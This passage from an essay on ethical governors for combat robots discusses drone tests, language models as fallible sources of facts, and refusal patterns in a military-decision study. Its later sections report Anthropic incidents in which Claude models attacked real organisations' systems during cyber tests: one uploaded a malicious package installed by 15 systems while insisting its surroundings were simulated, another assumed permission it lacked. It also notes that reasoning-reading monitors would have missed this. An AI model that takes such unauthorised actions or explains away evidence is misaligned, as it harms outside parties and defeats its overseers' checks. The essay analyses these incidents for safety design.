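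Diller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, using 215 variations of the scene. The drone classified enemies and bystanders well and usually completed its mission. However, it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in easy conditions. The conditions Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concern confidence in the identification and do not mention bystanders. An explicit rule might have corrected the fault, since the learned part of the system already recognised the bystanders.

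Testers can also replace the drone's vision with perfect information from the simulator. If the drone then behaves well, its vision was at fault, but if it still behaves badly, its reasoning was at fault. This separates the two parts of the computational load objection, missing knowledge and excessive inference.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a language model that improves written rules for robots. The model takes a rule, generates a situation that tests it, and uses the situation to write an amendment. For example, a rule against entering a protected building might gain an exception for rescuing people from a fire. This could help designers find exceptions before deployment, though only those that the model can generate.

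### Knowledge from a fallible source

Language models help most with knowledge of how actions affect the world. In the case of the chlorine tanker, a model given the cargo and wind direction could easily infer the danger to the apartment building. This ability also eases the problem of relevance. Models also have general knowledge of psychology, so a model could list the usual reasons for holding a knife over a fallen soldier, but it would still need evidence about this person to tell which reason applied.

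But the robot's rules then depend on claims that may be false. In the clinic example, the model could omit MedicalBuilding(clinic), and the ban would never apply. It could also falsely report that a warning was ignored, which would trigger the exception. Either way, the logic engine would reason correctly from faulty input. Even a low error rate adds up when a verdict depends on many facts. If a model gets each fact right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten out of ten right only about 82 per cent of the time.

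Designers can make some of these errors less dangerous by requiring better evidence for facts that remove protection than for facts that provide it. The engine might accept the model's classification of a building as a clinic, but require a record from the robot's own loudspeaker before accepting that anyone had ignored a warning. This works for warnings because a simple device can record them, but no device records whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting.

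The models have improved less at judging whether they have enough information. Li and colleagues removed between 20 and 80 per cent of the sentences from their scenarios and found that the models made much worse decisions. A commander with the same gaps would also decide worse, so it matters more whether the models detected the gaps and requested more information or held back. The study's score for decision quality covers target selection, use of resources, timing and protecting one's own forces, but gives no separate credit for detecting gaps. Refusals are not good evidence of caution either. The three commercial models all refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. The topic, rather than a lack of facts, apparently triggered the refusals.

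### Evidence that models explained away

A model can also have enough information and misinterpret it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them a real connection. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, published in July, attributed the attacks on real targets to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. The September assessment concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it.

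In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated. To find out whether this belief explained its behaviour, Anthropic edited the evidence to make the simulation less believable and restarted the model from points in the record. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the original evidence, without the preceding events, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

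Other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete copy. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

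Anthropic was studying hacking exercises, so any lesson for battlefield robots is an inference. The incidents suggest that a robot's judgement about whether it has enough information can depend on what it is trying to do. A model ordered to attack a convoy might explain away signs that the trucks were carrying refugees, and collecting more data might not change its decision. The copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context judged the evidence better, so a designer could give the robot's evidence to a separate model that does not know the mission. But that model might lack context it needed, such as a report that fighters had been disguising themselves as refugees.

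Newer models behave better, though not reliably. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which examine a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. An ethical governor that took all its facts from a language model would have the same weakness. If the model wrongly identified people in the street as actors in a training exercise, the governor would not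 apply its rules for protecting civilians.
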